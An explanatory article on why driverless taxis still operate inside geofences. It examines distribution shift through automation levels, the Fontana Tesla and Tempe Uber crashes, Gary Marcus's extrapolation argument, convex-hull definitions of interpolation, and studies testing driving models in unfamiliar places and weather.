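# Distribution shift and the limits of driverless cars: why they still operate inside geofences

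## What geofenced driving is and what distribution shift means

A driverless taxi carries passengers with nobody in the car responsible for driving. As of December 2026, people in more than a dozen US cities can hail one through a phone app. Every such service works inside a geofence, a map boundary that the car will not cross without a human driver. Cars sold to private buyers are not confined to particular cities, but they need a person in the driver's seat who watches the road or can at least take over when the car signals.

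One explanation for the gap is distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained and tested on and those it encounters in use. A system trained on wide, dry streets may drive worse on narrow, snowy ones. Other accounts attribute the geofence more to permits, the cost of preparing and serving a city, mapping, or liability.

### Driverless services and cars on sale in December 2026

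Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the largest driverless service in the United States. It operates in 15 cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*), and since October 14 anyone can hail its cars in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). The boundaries change quickly. In one week in October, Waymo enlarged five service areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Its cars currently stay off freeways. California banned them from its freeways on November 11, after several had entered construction zones, and Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets. Motional, backed by Hyundai, began driverless rides in parts of Las Vegas on December 2 (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*). In China, Pony.ai runs driverless taxis in Beijing, Shanghai,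 Guangzhou and Shenzhen. Tesla runs them in a few zones, and most of its roughly 1,300 robotaxis are in Texas and Florida, according to *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari).

Some cars sold to the public can drive themselves only while a driver supervises. Tesla sells its customers software under the name Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Mercedes-Benz has a system that drives from starting point to destination. King (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training*, classed it as "Level 2++", an industry label for capable systems that a driver must still watch.

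A few cars have gone further within tight limits. In 2022 Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany, a system that let drivers look away from the road in slow motorway traffic, provided they took over when prompted. General Motors plans eyes-off driving for a 2028 Cadillac, on highways first. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*, noted that only a few states, including California and Nevada, permit it. Lambert (2026), in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*, pointed out that Volkswagen's permit for eyes-off driving in the Chinese city of Hefei covers tests but not sales.

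### Automation levels

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering association SAE International, sets out the usual scale of six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The levels describe how driving tasks are divided between the person and the system, not how well the car drives. A driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. Each level applies to the feature in use, so one car can offer features at several levels.

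At Level 2, or partial automation, the system both steers and controls speed for long stretches. This is called supervised driving because the driver must keep watching for hazards and step in without waiting for a warning. A Level 2 system can work on almost any road because the driver handles whatever it misses. At Level 3, or eyes-off driving, the driver may look away but must take back control when alerted.

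A Level 4 (high automation) system does all of the driving within stated conditions and handles its own failures. If the power fails or conditions go beyond what the developer designed for, the car must bring itself to a safe stop without help from anyone on board. Driverless taxis are Level 4 systems. Nobody operates a Level 5 (full automation) car, which would drive wherever and whenever an ordinarily skilled person could.

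Moving from Level 2 to Level 4 changes who catches the errors, which makes the step harder than the numbering suggests. Sterling Anderson, the product chief at General Motors, argues that a gap separates systems that need a ready human from those that do not, although the levels look like a continuous scale. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) similarly calls the gradual improvement of a driver-assistance system "a false summit", because human supervisors deal with situations that the software would otherwise have to handle alone. Waymo has a commercial interest in that conclusion, since gradual improvement is Tesla's route. Even so, a mile in which a person could have intervened is weaker evidence that the software can drive alone than a mile in which nobody could.

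### The operational design domain, the geofence and remote assistance

A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed to operate in. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) lists weather, geography, time of day and the character of the road and traffic among these conditions. The geofence is the geographical part. Not every domain has one, and the glossary entry *operational design domain* gives the example of a feature for slow traffic on freeways, in fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction. A domain can also shrink while the geofence stays the same, as it did when Waymo suspended freeway driving but continued service on city streets.

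According to the University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, a developer has to show that the vehicle drives safely within the defined operating conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. If the developer doesn't have enough evidence to show this, the remedy may be to narrow the conditions. A geofence can therefore reflect the limits of the developer's evidence, even if the car would drive well on the next street.

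A geofence can also be a business decision. In Mobility Engineering Tech's *Building Geofences to Speed AV Adoption*, from around 2020, the analyst Jeremy Carlson said that a narrower scope gets a product to market sooner than "trying to do everything everywhere". He added that customers of mapping companies had come to prefer fresher data for smaller regions over long mileage. Both remarks treat the boundary as a way to reduce the number of different situations a car must handle, so this business reason is close to the distribution-shift explanation.

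People also support driverless cars from a distance. In remote assistance, staff outside the car give it information or suggest a path, while the car continues to drive itself. In remote driving, a person steers from a distance. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) presented the addition of these two terms as one of the more important changes in that year's revision. In a typical case for remote assistance, a police officer waves traffic through a red light, and the remote helper sees at once that the car may go. Such help covers some situations that training did not, so a driverless service can look better prepared for unfamiliar situations than its software is. But the car must first detect that something is unusual, and misclassifying a closed lane as open would not trigger a request for help.

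### How a driving system works

Driving software works in stages. The first is sensing. Cameras read signs and the colour of traffic lights, lidar measures distance and shape with laser pulses, and radar tracks speed and works through rain, fog and dust. Many systems also compare the sensor data with a high-definition map, a detailed prior survey of lanes, signals and kerbs. The second stage detects objects and locates them in three dimensions, the third predicts how each will move over the next few seconds, and the fourth plans a path and a speed.

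In early systems, programmers wrote much of this by hand. For instance, they decided that the record of another vehicle should hold its type, speed and turn signal state, as Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* recounts. Learned networks have since taken over most of this work. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model with three large learned parts. One fuses the sensor data into objects, fast enough for emergencies. Another, a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire beside a clear lane, it can signal that the car should turn around. The third, a decoder, uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and propose a path. A separate validation layer then checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic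 law.

An end-to-end model replaces separately built stages with one trained network that turns sensor data into a driving path. Tesla and the British company Wayve describe their systems this way. Waymo keeps its three parts but trains them together. When the final path is wrong, the error signal passes back through the decoder and adjusts the earlier parts too. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo says that "end-to-end" describes how a system is trained and doesn't specify its architecture. Understanding AI suggests that the designs may differ less than the companies admit.

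The difference matters for distribution shift in two ways. First, a hand-written rule such as "stop at a red light" applies in every city, provided the car detects the light, whereas learned behaviour depends on the training examples. But rules fail in cases the programmer did not foresee, and Wayve argues that a single learned network adapts more easily to new cities. Second, separate parts make faults easier to find, because engineers can check whether the detector found the pedestrian before they investigate why the planner did not stop the car.

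Sensors and maps are also in dispute. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo executive argued against Tesla's reliance on cameras alone, saying that better AI cannot make up for poor sensing, and said the same of maps. Axios judged that Waymo's experience gives the argument weight but does not settle the debate.

### Distribution shift defined

Here x is what the car senses at a given moment, including the last few seconds, and y is the right response, such as a safe path. Training examples come from a probability distribution P(x, y), which describes how often each scene occurs together with each right response. When the car is in use, the pairs come from a distribution Q(x, y), and distribution shift means that Q differs from P. Since P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x), and Q factors the same way, the two can differ in either factor.

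**Covariate shift** is a change in the mix of situations while the right response to each stays the same (Q(x) ≠ P(x), but Q(y | x) = P(y | x)). For example, suppose a car makes a mistake in 1 of 1,000 dry scenes and in 20 of 1,000 snowy ones. In a city where 1 per cent of scenes are snowy, it makes about 1.2 mistakes per 1,000 scenes. Where 20 per cent are snowy, the same software makes 4.8, about four times as many.

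**Concept shift** is a change in the right response to the same scene, written Q(y | x) ≠ P(y | x). In most of the United States, a driver may turn right at a red light after stopping unless a sign forbids it, but in New York City the turn is illegal unless a sign allows it. Two junctions can therefore look identical and require opposite decisions, and a model cannot learn New York's rule from footage of places with the other rule, however much it is given.

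Whether a change counts as concept shift or covariate shift depends on what x contains. If the car's input includes a map that records the local rule, the two junctions no longer produce the same x, and the concept shift becomes a covariate shift. This is one reason why local maps and preparation can matter even for a car with good perception.

Covariate shift is the milder problem as long as the training data include some examples of every kind of scene. The expected error in the new place is then the average error on the old data, with each scene weighted by Q(x)/P(x), or how much more common it is in the new place. Developers can estimate this error and collect more data on scenes with too little coverage. The formula fails where P(x) is zero, as with snow for a fleet that has never recorded any, because there are no examples to reweight.

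In *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, Sikar and Garcez (2024) trained a network to steer a simulated car, then brightened or darkened the recorded images in steps. Brightness does not change the correct steering angle, so this is pure covariate shift. On a scale of 0 to 255, the network coped with a shift of 40, barely followed the road at 80 and had stopped steering usefully at 120. They propose that a system should give up control beyond a measured threshold of this kind. The test covered only one simple sort of change on a simulated track, but it helps explain what a geofence does. A geofence applies the same idea more crudely, because it measures where the car is rather than how unfamiliar the scene looks.

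The tests were also open-loop, meaning they compared a model's output with recorded driving, so a bad steering choice had no effect on the next image. In a closed-loop test, the model drives and its choices determine what it sees next, which adds another source of distribution shift. A car that drifts half a metre out of its lane gets a view that is rare in recordings of good driving, and may then drift further.

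Distribution shift can occur between places or over time. Moving from Phoenix to Boston changes the streets, the weather and other drivers' habits all at once. A single street can also change when a crew closes a lane, a storm floods an underpass or a new kind of scooter appears. A geofence avoids the differences between places but doesn't prevent change inside its boundary. For example, Waymo had driven on California freeways for years before its cars entered the closed lanes.

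Even that case may not be distribution shift in the strict sense. Driving has a long tail, meaning many kinds of event that are each rare but not rare as a group. If lane closures were as rare in the training data as they are on the road, P and Q match, and the problem is too few examples. The remedy may be the same as for distribution shift, but a geofence would not have helped.

Interpolation means handling a new case that lies between or close to training examples, such as a familiar van in an unfamiliar colour. Extrapolation means handling a case outside the range of those examples. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus sees difficulty with extrapolation as the central weakness of driverless cars.

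### The claim to test

The claim is that distribution shift, more than law or cost, keeps driverless cars inside geofences. If this is right, the same software should perform measurably worse in new places and conditions, geofences should remain even where the law would allow their removal, and they should expand as local evidence builds up.

Early evidence is mixed on whether regulation explains the geofences. In the December news survey, Walford reports the view that state approvals are the main limit on commercial growth, and Kothari observes that Tesla has concentrated its robotaxis in states with fewer restrictions. But Tesla's service also has a boundary in Austin, where the rules are light, and in early December the company was extending it suburb by suburb. Regulation does not easily explain that boundary, though the cost of running a larger area might.

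Permits and distribution shift are also hard to separate as causes. California's freeway ban is a legal restriction, but the regulator imposed it because of how Waymo's cars had driven. Waymo must show that the cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before it may return to freeways.

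## The overturned trailer: whether driving requires extrapolation

At about 2:30 a.m. on May 5, 2021, a Tesla Model 3 struck an overturned truck on a freeway in Fontana, California, killing its 35-year-old driver, Steven Hendrickson. In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, Gary Marcus uses this crash to explain why driverless cars have been so hard to complete. He quotes Philip Koopman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, who suggested that the system had never been trained on pictures of an overturned double trailer. The trailer had lights, but in unusual positions, and the system "just didn't know what it was". A person would have seen that something big was in the road.

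### What is known about the crash

Reuters reported that the truck had overturned only five minutes earlier and was blocking two lanes. The California Highway Patrol said on May 13 that Autopilot, Tesla's system for steering within a lane and controlling speed, was on, but retracted this a day later, according to InsideEVs' *CHP Said Autopilot Was Engaged In Fatal Tesla Crash, Denied It Later*. The Wall Street Journal later matched state crash reports with data that Tesla had submitted to federal regulators. In a video about the results, whose subtitles VoiceTube reposted, the Journal said the car was on Autopilot. This is consistent with Tesla's account that the car warned Hendrickson 19 times to keep his hands on the wheel and started braking before the impact.

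Autopilot was a Level 2 system, so the driver was supposed to catch what it missed. Hendrickson had posted videos of himself riding with his hands off the wheel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla driver in fatal California crash had posted videos of himself* (2021), but the videos do not show what he was doing that night. Late reactions were common in Autopilot crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, found that the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 crashes it analysed in detail. In a larger set of 135, 82 per cent of drivers braked less than a second before the crash or not at all.

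Koopman was interpreting video and partial data from the car, and other explanations fit the same facts. If the car did start braking, it had detected something, but too late. In a similar crash near Los Angeles that year, one of a Tesla's cameras detected a wrecked pickup truck and another did not. A former Tesla employee who had labelled training images told the Journal that he often saw cameras disagree about where an object was. In 31 of the 222 crashes the Journal reconstructed, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to stop or yield for an obstacle ahead, including one as ordinary as a stopped police car in Orlando. Tesla's training images almost certainly included police cars, so a general weakness with stationary objects may explain the Fontana crash just as well as a category missing from the training images does.

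A crash in Florida in 2016, in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove into the side of a trailer crossing its path, is better evidence of a missing category. According to NHTSA's report, quoted in Hackaday's *Autopilots Don't Kill Drivers, Humans Do* (2017), the side of a tractor trailer would not be a "true" target in the vision system's dataset. Tesla therefore knew of the gap, yet its cars hit the sides of crossing trailers again in Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019 and in Warrenton, Virginia, in 2023. Both crashes were fatal. The Fontana crash also had a precedent. The Drive's *Autopilot Blamed for Tesla's Crash Into Overturned Truck* describes a collision with an overturned truck in Taiwan a year earlier. These repeated crashes fit Marcus's view that more examples are not enough, but poor sensing would also explain them.

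### The argument from outliers

Marcus's argument does not depend on this one crash. It runs as follows:

1. A neural network does well on cases close to its training examples and badly on cases far from them.
2. However many examples a developer collects, the road keeps producing cases that are far from all of them.
3. More data of the same kind will therefore reduce the failures but never finish the job. That takes software that can apply abstract rules.

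His evidence about networks goes back to experiments from 1998. He described one of them to Hoffmann in *'Not on the Best Path'*. He trained small networks, with a single layer of units between input and output, to return whatever number they received. He wrote the numbers in binary and used only even ones for training. The networks returned some new even numbers correctly but failed systematically on odd ones.

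An even number in binary always ends in 0, so the correct last digit was 0 throughout training, and the network learned to put 0 there whatever the input. Given 1011 (eleven), such a network tends to return 1010 (ten). Its success with the other digits does not help, because each output digit has its own final connections, which adjust only to errors in that digit. The examples also did not determine which rule was right, since "copy the number" and "copy everything except the last digit, then write 0" fit every even number equally well. In the training distribution, P(x) was zero for every odd number.

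Marcus expects driving to keep producing gaps like this. In *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes* (2023), he argued that nobody can list all the strange things that happen on roads. He repeated examples from a 2016 interview, including snow, parades, and New York driving for a car that had learned among the relaxed drivers of Palo Alto, but conceded that snow and rain had since become less of a problem. What counts as an outlier changes as developers collect data, so his argument holds only if new outliers keep appearing often enough to matter.

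That rate is the weak point in the conclusion. A driverless service only has to fail rarely enough, and with little enough harm, for people and regulators to accept it. If strange cases cause fewer deaths than drunk or tired drivers do, driverless cars may be good enough for practical use even though some outliers remain. Marcus's premises support the claim that failures will continue, but not any particular number of them. His forecasts about driverless cars and general AI need a stronger claim, and Waymo's driverless service is evidence against the strongest version, at least inside geofences.

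His remedy is to combine networks with explicit rules. In the 1990s he and the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that children learn the English past tense in two ways. They learn irregular forms such as "sang" by similarity, and apply a rule, "add -ed", to the rest. The rule works even for a verb nobody has heard before, as in Pinker's "outgorbacheved". A similar rule for a car would be "don't run into big things", which applies to a trailer in any position. Driverless cars already contain some software of this kind, such as Waymo's validation layer.

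### The convex hull

The argument relies on the word "far", which Marcus does not define precisely. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) gave one precise definition in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. They classed a new case as interpolation if it lies inside or on the edge of the convex hull of the training examples, and as extrapolation if it lies outside.

Suppose a developer records only the width and height of each obstacle, so each example can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper. The convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) describes it as the smallest polygon that contains the data. An obstacle of medium width and height will usually fall inside the hull, and one taller than any in the data falls outside. More generally, a point x is in the hull of x₁, …, x_N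 if it is a weighted average of them, x = w₁x₁ + … + w_N x_N, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1.

A camera image has a measurement for every pixel, often millions in all. With so many dimensions, almost every new image is outside the hull. A point is outside if it is more extreme than every training example in even one direction, and extra dimensions provide many more directions.

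Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988 for points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point lies in the hull of N earlier ones approaches 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and 0 if N is below it. The theorem describes a limit, so figures for any particular d are rough. The threshold is about 50 examples in 20 dimensions, about 11 trillion in 100, and about 6 × 10²⁷ in 200, which is far more than any fleet could record.

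Real images gave a similar result, although they are not spread evenly through a ball. Balestriero and colleagues found that the share of test images inside the hull fell exponentially as they used more dimensions. The same was true of the features that a trained network computes from an image. For ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, 90 per cent of test images were inside the hull with 10 of the network's 512 features, 26 per cent with 20 features, and 1 per cent with 30. Networks correctly classify many of the images outside the hull, so by this definition nearly all of their successes are extrapolation.

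This refutes the idea that networks work only inside the hull. It also means that a scene's being outside the hull is not evidence of distribution shift. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that high-dimensional data require extrapolation in this sense even when the training and test examples come from the same distribution.

This does not undermine Marcus's experiment, however. If each binary digit is a coordinate, the numbers are the corners of a cube or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and no corner lies in the hull of the others. The new even numbers that his networks copied correctly were therefore outside the hull of the training examples, as were the odd numbers they got wrong. Since the definition does not separate the successes from the failures, it cannot show that the failures were unimportant. Balestriero and colleagues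 themselves call for geometric definitions that correspond better to performance.

### More useful measures of distance

Photographs of a van turning on the spot form a curve in pixel space. The view at 45 degrees comes between the views at 0 and 90 degrees, but its pixels are not an average of theirs, so it lies outside the convex hull of the other two. If we measure only the van's angle, the curve becomes a straight line and the 45-degree view lies inside the hull.

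Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, applied this idea to image classifiers. He compressed the 128 values in a network's last hidden layer into a few numbers, then reconstructed the values and checked that the network still classified accurately. Four to eight numbers were enough, and in this smaller space most test images lay inside the hull. An image's distance from the training examples predicted errors better than whether it lay inside the hull, and distance was more strongly linked to errors in better networks. This supports Marcus's premise that networks do best near their training examples. However, the tests used handwritten digits and very small photographs, which are much simpler than traffic.

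For driving, a useful measure of distance between scenes would compare the features that affect what the car should do. Developers can also count training examples by kind of situation, such as a stationary obstacle in a freeway lane at night with no working tail lights. How far an overturned trailer is from the training examples depends on the task. It may be far from them if the car has to name it, because its lights and wheels are in odd places, but close if the car only has to decide whether the lane is clear. Learned features can also mislead. A network that never had to distinguish a dark trailer from an empty road at night may compute similar features for both, so the dangerous scene would be measured as close to ordinary ones.

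In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) distinguishes local from broad generalization. Local generalization, or robustness, means coping with anticipated variation in a fixed setting. Broad generalization, or flexibility, means handling a wide range of tasks and environments without further human help. Local generalization can extend past the edge of the hull. Bonnasse-Gahot explains that performance declines gradually outside it, and that a case inside can still be far from every example.

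A taxi service in a mapped district with mild weather depends mostly on local generalization, while a car that can drive anywhere needs broad generalization. A geofence lets developers anticipate more of the variation, so distribution shift could explain the boundary. But a truck can overturn on a road that the fleet drives every day. Marcus's argument is therefore a better explanation of why driverless cars are difficult in general than of where their boundaries lie. Explaining the boundaries requires evidence that the software does worse in new places, which controlled tests can provide.

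### Hand-designed rules and the Tempe crash

Explicit rules can fail on unusual cases too. On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with an operator on board, along a route that Uber had mapped in advance. The road was dry and lit. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed how the software had interpreted the woman.

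| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 to 3.9 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
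| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Several design rules that worked in ordinary traffic failed in combination. The software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would continue along it. It assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, and NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Whenever an object's classification changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that the woman was moving sideways. It treated an unknown object as stationary, and as an obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path.

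Another rule delayed braking. Because Uber was worried about false alarms, the software waited one second when a hazard called for hard braking, to check the hazard or let the operator take over. If braking could no longer prevent the collision, the software only sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. At 45 miles per hour, or about 20 metres per second, a car braking at the software's limit of 7 m/s² needs v²/2a = 20²/14, or about 29 metres, to stop. At its original speed, it would cover that distance in 1.4 seconds. The software recognized the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, so the car could not have stopped in time even without the delay, and brakes also need time to build up force.

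The rules were only part of the cause. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticized Uber's safety culture and its decision to disable the Volvo's own emergency braking without fully replacing it. The perception software also failed, never classifying the victim as a pedestrian.

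Marcus could reply that "don't run into big things" is more general than any of Uber's rules. But to apply it in Tempe, the car had to predict that an object in the next lane would soon enter its own and decide how certain to be before braking hard, and the rule doesn't specify how to do either.

Rules make some faults easier to repair. Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The revision included other changes, so the simulation does not show how much the new rules contributed.

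### Avoiding an object without recognizing it

The best reply to Koopman's example is that a car can avoid a trailer without recognizing it. Lidar pulses reflect off an overturned trailer as they do off an upright one, and a cluster of reflections above the road surface indicates that something is there. Occupancy prediction also detects objects without having to identify them. It uses a learned network, which can work from cameras alone, to estimate whether each small block of space around the car is full or empty.

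This also weakens the comparison with Marcus's experiment. The last digit never varied in his training data, but every recorded drive contains both occupied and empty space, and solid objects of many shapes. For a network that learns to tell occupied space from empty space, an overturned trailer may be no more unfamiliar than a new even number was to Marcus's network. The Fontana crash may therefore be better evidence about Autopilot, which relied mainly on cameras, than about neural networks in general. But camera-based occupancy is still a learned estimate and can miss a dark surface at night, whereas lidar measures distance directly.

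A driverless car has to predict where a moving object will go as well as detect it. The Uber car's lidar detected the woman as an unknown object 5.2 seconds before impact, early enough to stop, but the car hit her because it predicted her movement wrongly. To predict an object's movement, a system often needs to know what kind of object it is, or at least keep track of how it has been moving.

Some detected objects are harmless. A car that brakes hard for every plastic bag or pile of leaves may cause a crash behind it, so it needs some ability to tell what it can safely drive through. Uber introduced its braking delay to deal with false alarms. Making a car less likely to react to false alarms also makes it more likely to ignore a real obstacle.

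Some hazards, unlike an overturned trailer, don't physically block the road. In August 2023, a driverless car in San Francisco got stuck in wet concrete, which Marcus cites as a new kind of edge case. Wet concrete and floodwater can look like ordinary flat surfaces to a system that checks only for obstacles. The car has to recognize the material or infer from barriers and workers that it should not drive there.

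A car can also avoid collisions and still break traffic law or fail to use ordinary caution. It may detect every cone beside a closed lane and steer between them into the lane. It may leave plenty of room as it passes a school bus whose flashing lights require it to stop. In Marcus's example of a parade, a person would wait for the crowd even if there were a gap wide enough to drive through.

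## Driving models tested in places and weather they were not trained on

Researchers can check whether driving software gets worse in unfamiliar places by training a model on data from one place and testing it on data from another. This measures errors directly, so it does not depend on a definition of distance such as the convex hull, which failed to separate the successes from the failures. Researchers have run such experiments on object detection, motion prediction and steering. Most used small research models, and the experiments from before 2025 are mainly of historical interest because models were much weaker then.

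### Detecting cars in another country

In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained lidar-based detectors on five public driving datasets and tested each detector on all five. The German dataset, KITTI, covers Karlsruhe and its surroundings in daylight and clear weather. The others come from US cities, and one also includes Singapore.

Each detector had to draw a three-dimensional box around every car. A box counted as correct if the space it shared with the true box was more than 70 per cent of the space the two boxes covered together. The score, average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses cars or draws wrong boxes. On unobstructed cars within 30 metres in Waymo's data, a detector trained on that data scored 85.3, while the German-trained detector scored 11.9.

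The German-trained detector could score this low without missing most of the cars. When the researchers ignored height and compared the boxes from above, it scored 45.2, against 90.1 for the local detector. On the German data, detectors trained elsewhere did about as well as the local one once the required overlap was below 40 per cent, because they had found the cars but misjudged their dimensions.

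Small errors in each dimension are enough to fail the test. Suppose a vehicle is 5 metres long, 2 wide and 1.9 high, and the detector draws a box of 4 by 1.8 by 1.5 metres inside the true one. The overlap seen from above is 7.2/10, or 72 per cent, which passes, but the overlap in three dimensions is 10.8/19, or 57 per cent, which fails.

Cars in the German data are smaller than those in the US data. The Volkswagen Golf, then Germany's best-selling car, is about 4 metres long, while the Ford F-Series truck, the US best-seller, is more than 5. Lidar reaches only the near sides of a vehicle, so the detector estimates the rest from the vehicles in its training data. Larger cars are a covariate shift for the driving task as a whole, since a driver should avoid large and small cars alike, but they are partly a concept shift for the detector, because the same view of a tailgate can belong to a longer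 vehicle.

Wang and colleagues tried several corrections on the German-trained detector and tested the results on the same Waymo cases:

| Correction | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 11.9 |
| Add the difference in average car size to each predicted box | 16.2 |
| Resize the cars in the German training data, then train further | 53.3 |
| Train further on 10 labelled scenes from the Waymo data | 70.9 |
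| Give each detected car its true size | 77.1 |
| Train on the Waymo data from the start | 85.3 |

Giving each car its true size closed almost nine tenths of the gap, but this only diagnoses the problem because it uses the right answers. Resizing the training cars closed more than half and needs only the average dimensions of local cars, which a developer could get from sales or registration records. Adding the size difference to the predictions worked badly because the detector had already partly adjusted to the larger vehicles in front of it. For a detector trained on Waymo's data and tested on the German data, this correction overshot and lowered the score from 13.1 to 3.9.

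The collections also differed in their sensors, so the change of place did not cause all of the drop. The nuScenes collection, from Boston and Singapore, used a single 32-beam lidar that gave a sparse picture, and even the detector trained on it scored only 38.1 there. When detections were scored in a view from above, that detector did better on data from Waymo (78.8) and the ride-hailing company Lyft (89.0), which came from unfamiliar streets but better lidars, than on its own data (73.4).

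### Predicting movement in another city

In *Shifts*, Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) released 600,000 ten-second scenes from the self-driving fleet of the Russian company Yandex. A model receives a detailed map and the first five seconds of traffic, then predicts how a vehicle will move in the next five. The training scenes come from Moscow without rain or snow. The main test adds scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, Michigan, some with rain or snow.

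The researchers let each model produce up to five paths and measured how far the closest one was from the vehicle's actual path. For the model that did best on this measure, the average error was 0.73 metres on new Moscow scenes and 0.92 metres on the shifted ones, an increase of 26 per cent. The increase depended heavily on which new places were tested, and was only 9 per cent on a separate set from Skolkovo and Innopolis in Russia and Modiin in Israel.

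These increases are much smaller than the collapse in object detection. One likely reason is that the prediction models started from a list of objects and a map, so differences between sensors and car shapes mattered less. The test changed place and weather together, so it does not show how much each contributed. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a newer benchmark, re-divides existing datasets to let researchers vary road layout and driver behaviour separately.

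Malinin and colleagues also explain that a fleet's data are narrow because operating in a new location is expensive. Companies therefore concentrate their cars in a few places and encounter distribution shift when they expand.

### Changing one condition at a time

Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, varied five conditions separately: scene, season, weather, time of day, and whether the other road users were cars or animals. They ran closed-loop tests in VISTA, a simulator that redraws images from real drives to match the simulated car's position, so the images were fairly realistic. A run counted as a success if the car drove for 200 steps, just under seven seconds at 30 steps per second, without a failure that stopped the run.

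Averaged over their models, single changes reduced success as follows:

| Change | Average drop (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Rural to urban | 31 |
| Day to night | 31 |
| Summer to spring | 15 |
| Cars to animals | 10 |
| Summer to autumn | 10 |
| Dry to rain | 7 |

Some other seasonal changes were far worse, with a drop of 85 per cent when models trained in autumn were tested in spring. That figure is hard to interpret because the study's autumn training data came from a single recorded drive.

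The urban and night changes together reduced success by 29 per cent, slightly less than the 31 per cent drop from either change alone. If the two effects were independent, the combined drop would have been 52 per cent, leaving 0.69 × 0.69, or 48 per cent, of the successes. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting makes edges visible again at night. By contrast, changing from spring to summer and from day to night together reduced success by 81 per cent.

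The choice of recorded streets may explain some of these oddities. One model, trained only on dry rural roads on summer days, succeeded in 61 per cent of urban runs on dry days, 81 per cent in rain and 85 per cent on dry nights. Rain and darkness are unlikely to make city driving easier, so the streets recorded for each condition probably differed in difficulty, and the ranking of conditions is therefore rough.

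The study also compared ways to make a model less sensitive to change. A small image network trained from scratch succeeded in every run under its training conditions, but in only 63 per cent of runs with one condition changed and 49 per cent with three. The researchers gave a similar network image features from BLIP-2, a large model already trained on general images and text. That version succeeded in 88 to 90 per cent of runs whether one, two or three conditions changed. It took about 2.4 seconds to process each image, during which a car at 20 metres per second travels 47 metres. Features from DINO, another general image model, gave an average success rate of 84 per cent and took roughly 40 milliseconds per image, which is fast enough to be practical.

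Broader driving data helped less. Adding rural night drives to the BLIP-2 version's training raised its success on dry urban days from 61 to 70 per cent, while success under the original conditions fell from 100 to 98 per cent. The number of drives had an even smaller effect. With season and network held fixed, increasing it from 5 to 14 raised average success under changed conditions from 52 to 57 per cent. Training on snowy winter days gave 98 per cent success when one condition changed, compared with 65 per cent for summer training, but this advantage disappeared when two conditions changed.

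These results support the idea that distribution shift harms driving models, and suggest that very general training can remove much of the harm. But they come from a simulator with coarse categories and from models far below commercial standards, since a car that failed in 4 of 10 seven-second drives could not operate anywhere.

### How a car moves itself into unfamiliar situations

A car that drifts in its lane can create its own distribution shift, even on a familiar road. In imitation learning, a planner learns to copy recorded human drivers, who mostly stay near the middle of the lane. Suppose the planner steers slightly too far left and the car ends up 40 centimetres off centre. The recordings contain few examples of how to steer back from there, so the planner's next command is more likely to be wrong. It may take the car to 70 centimetres, where the planner has even fewer examples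 to draw on.

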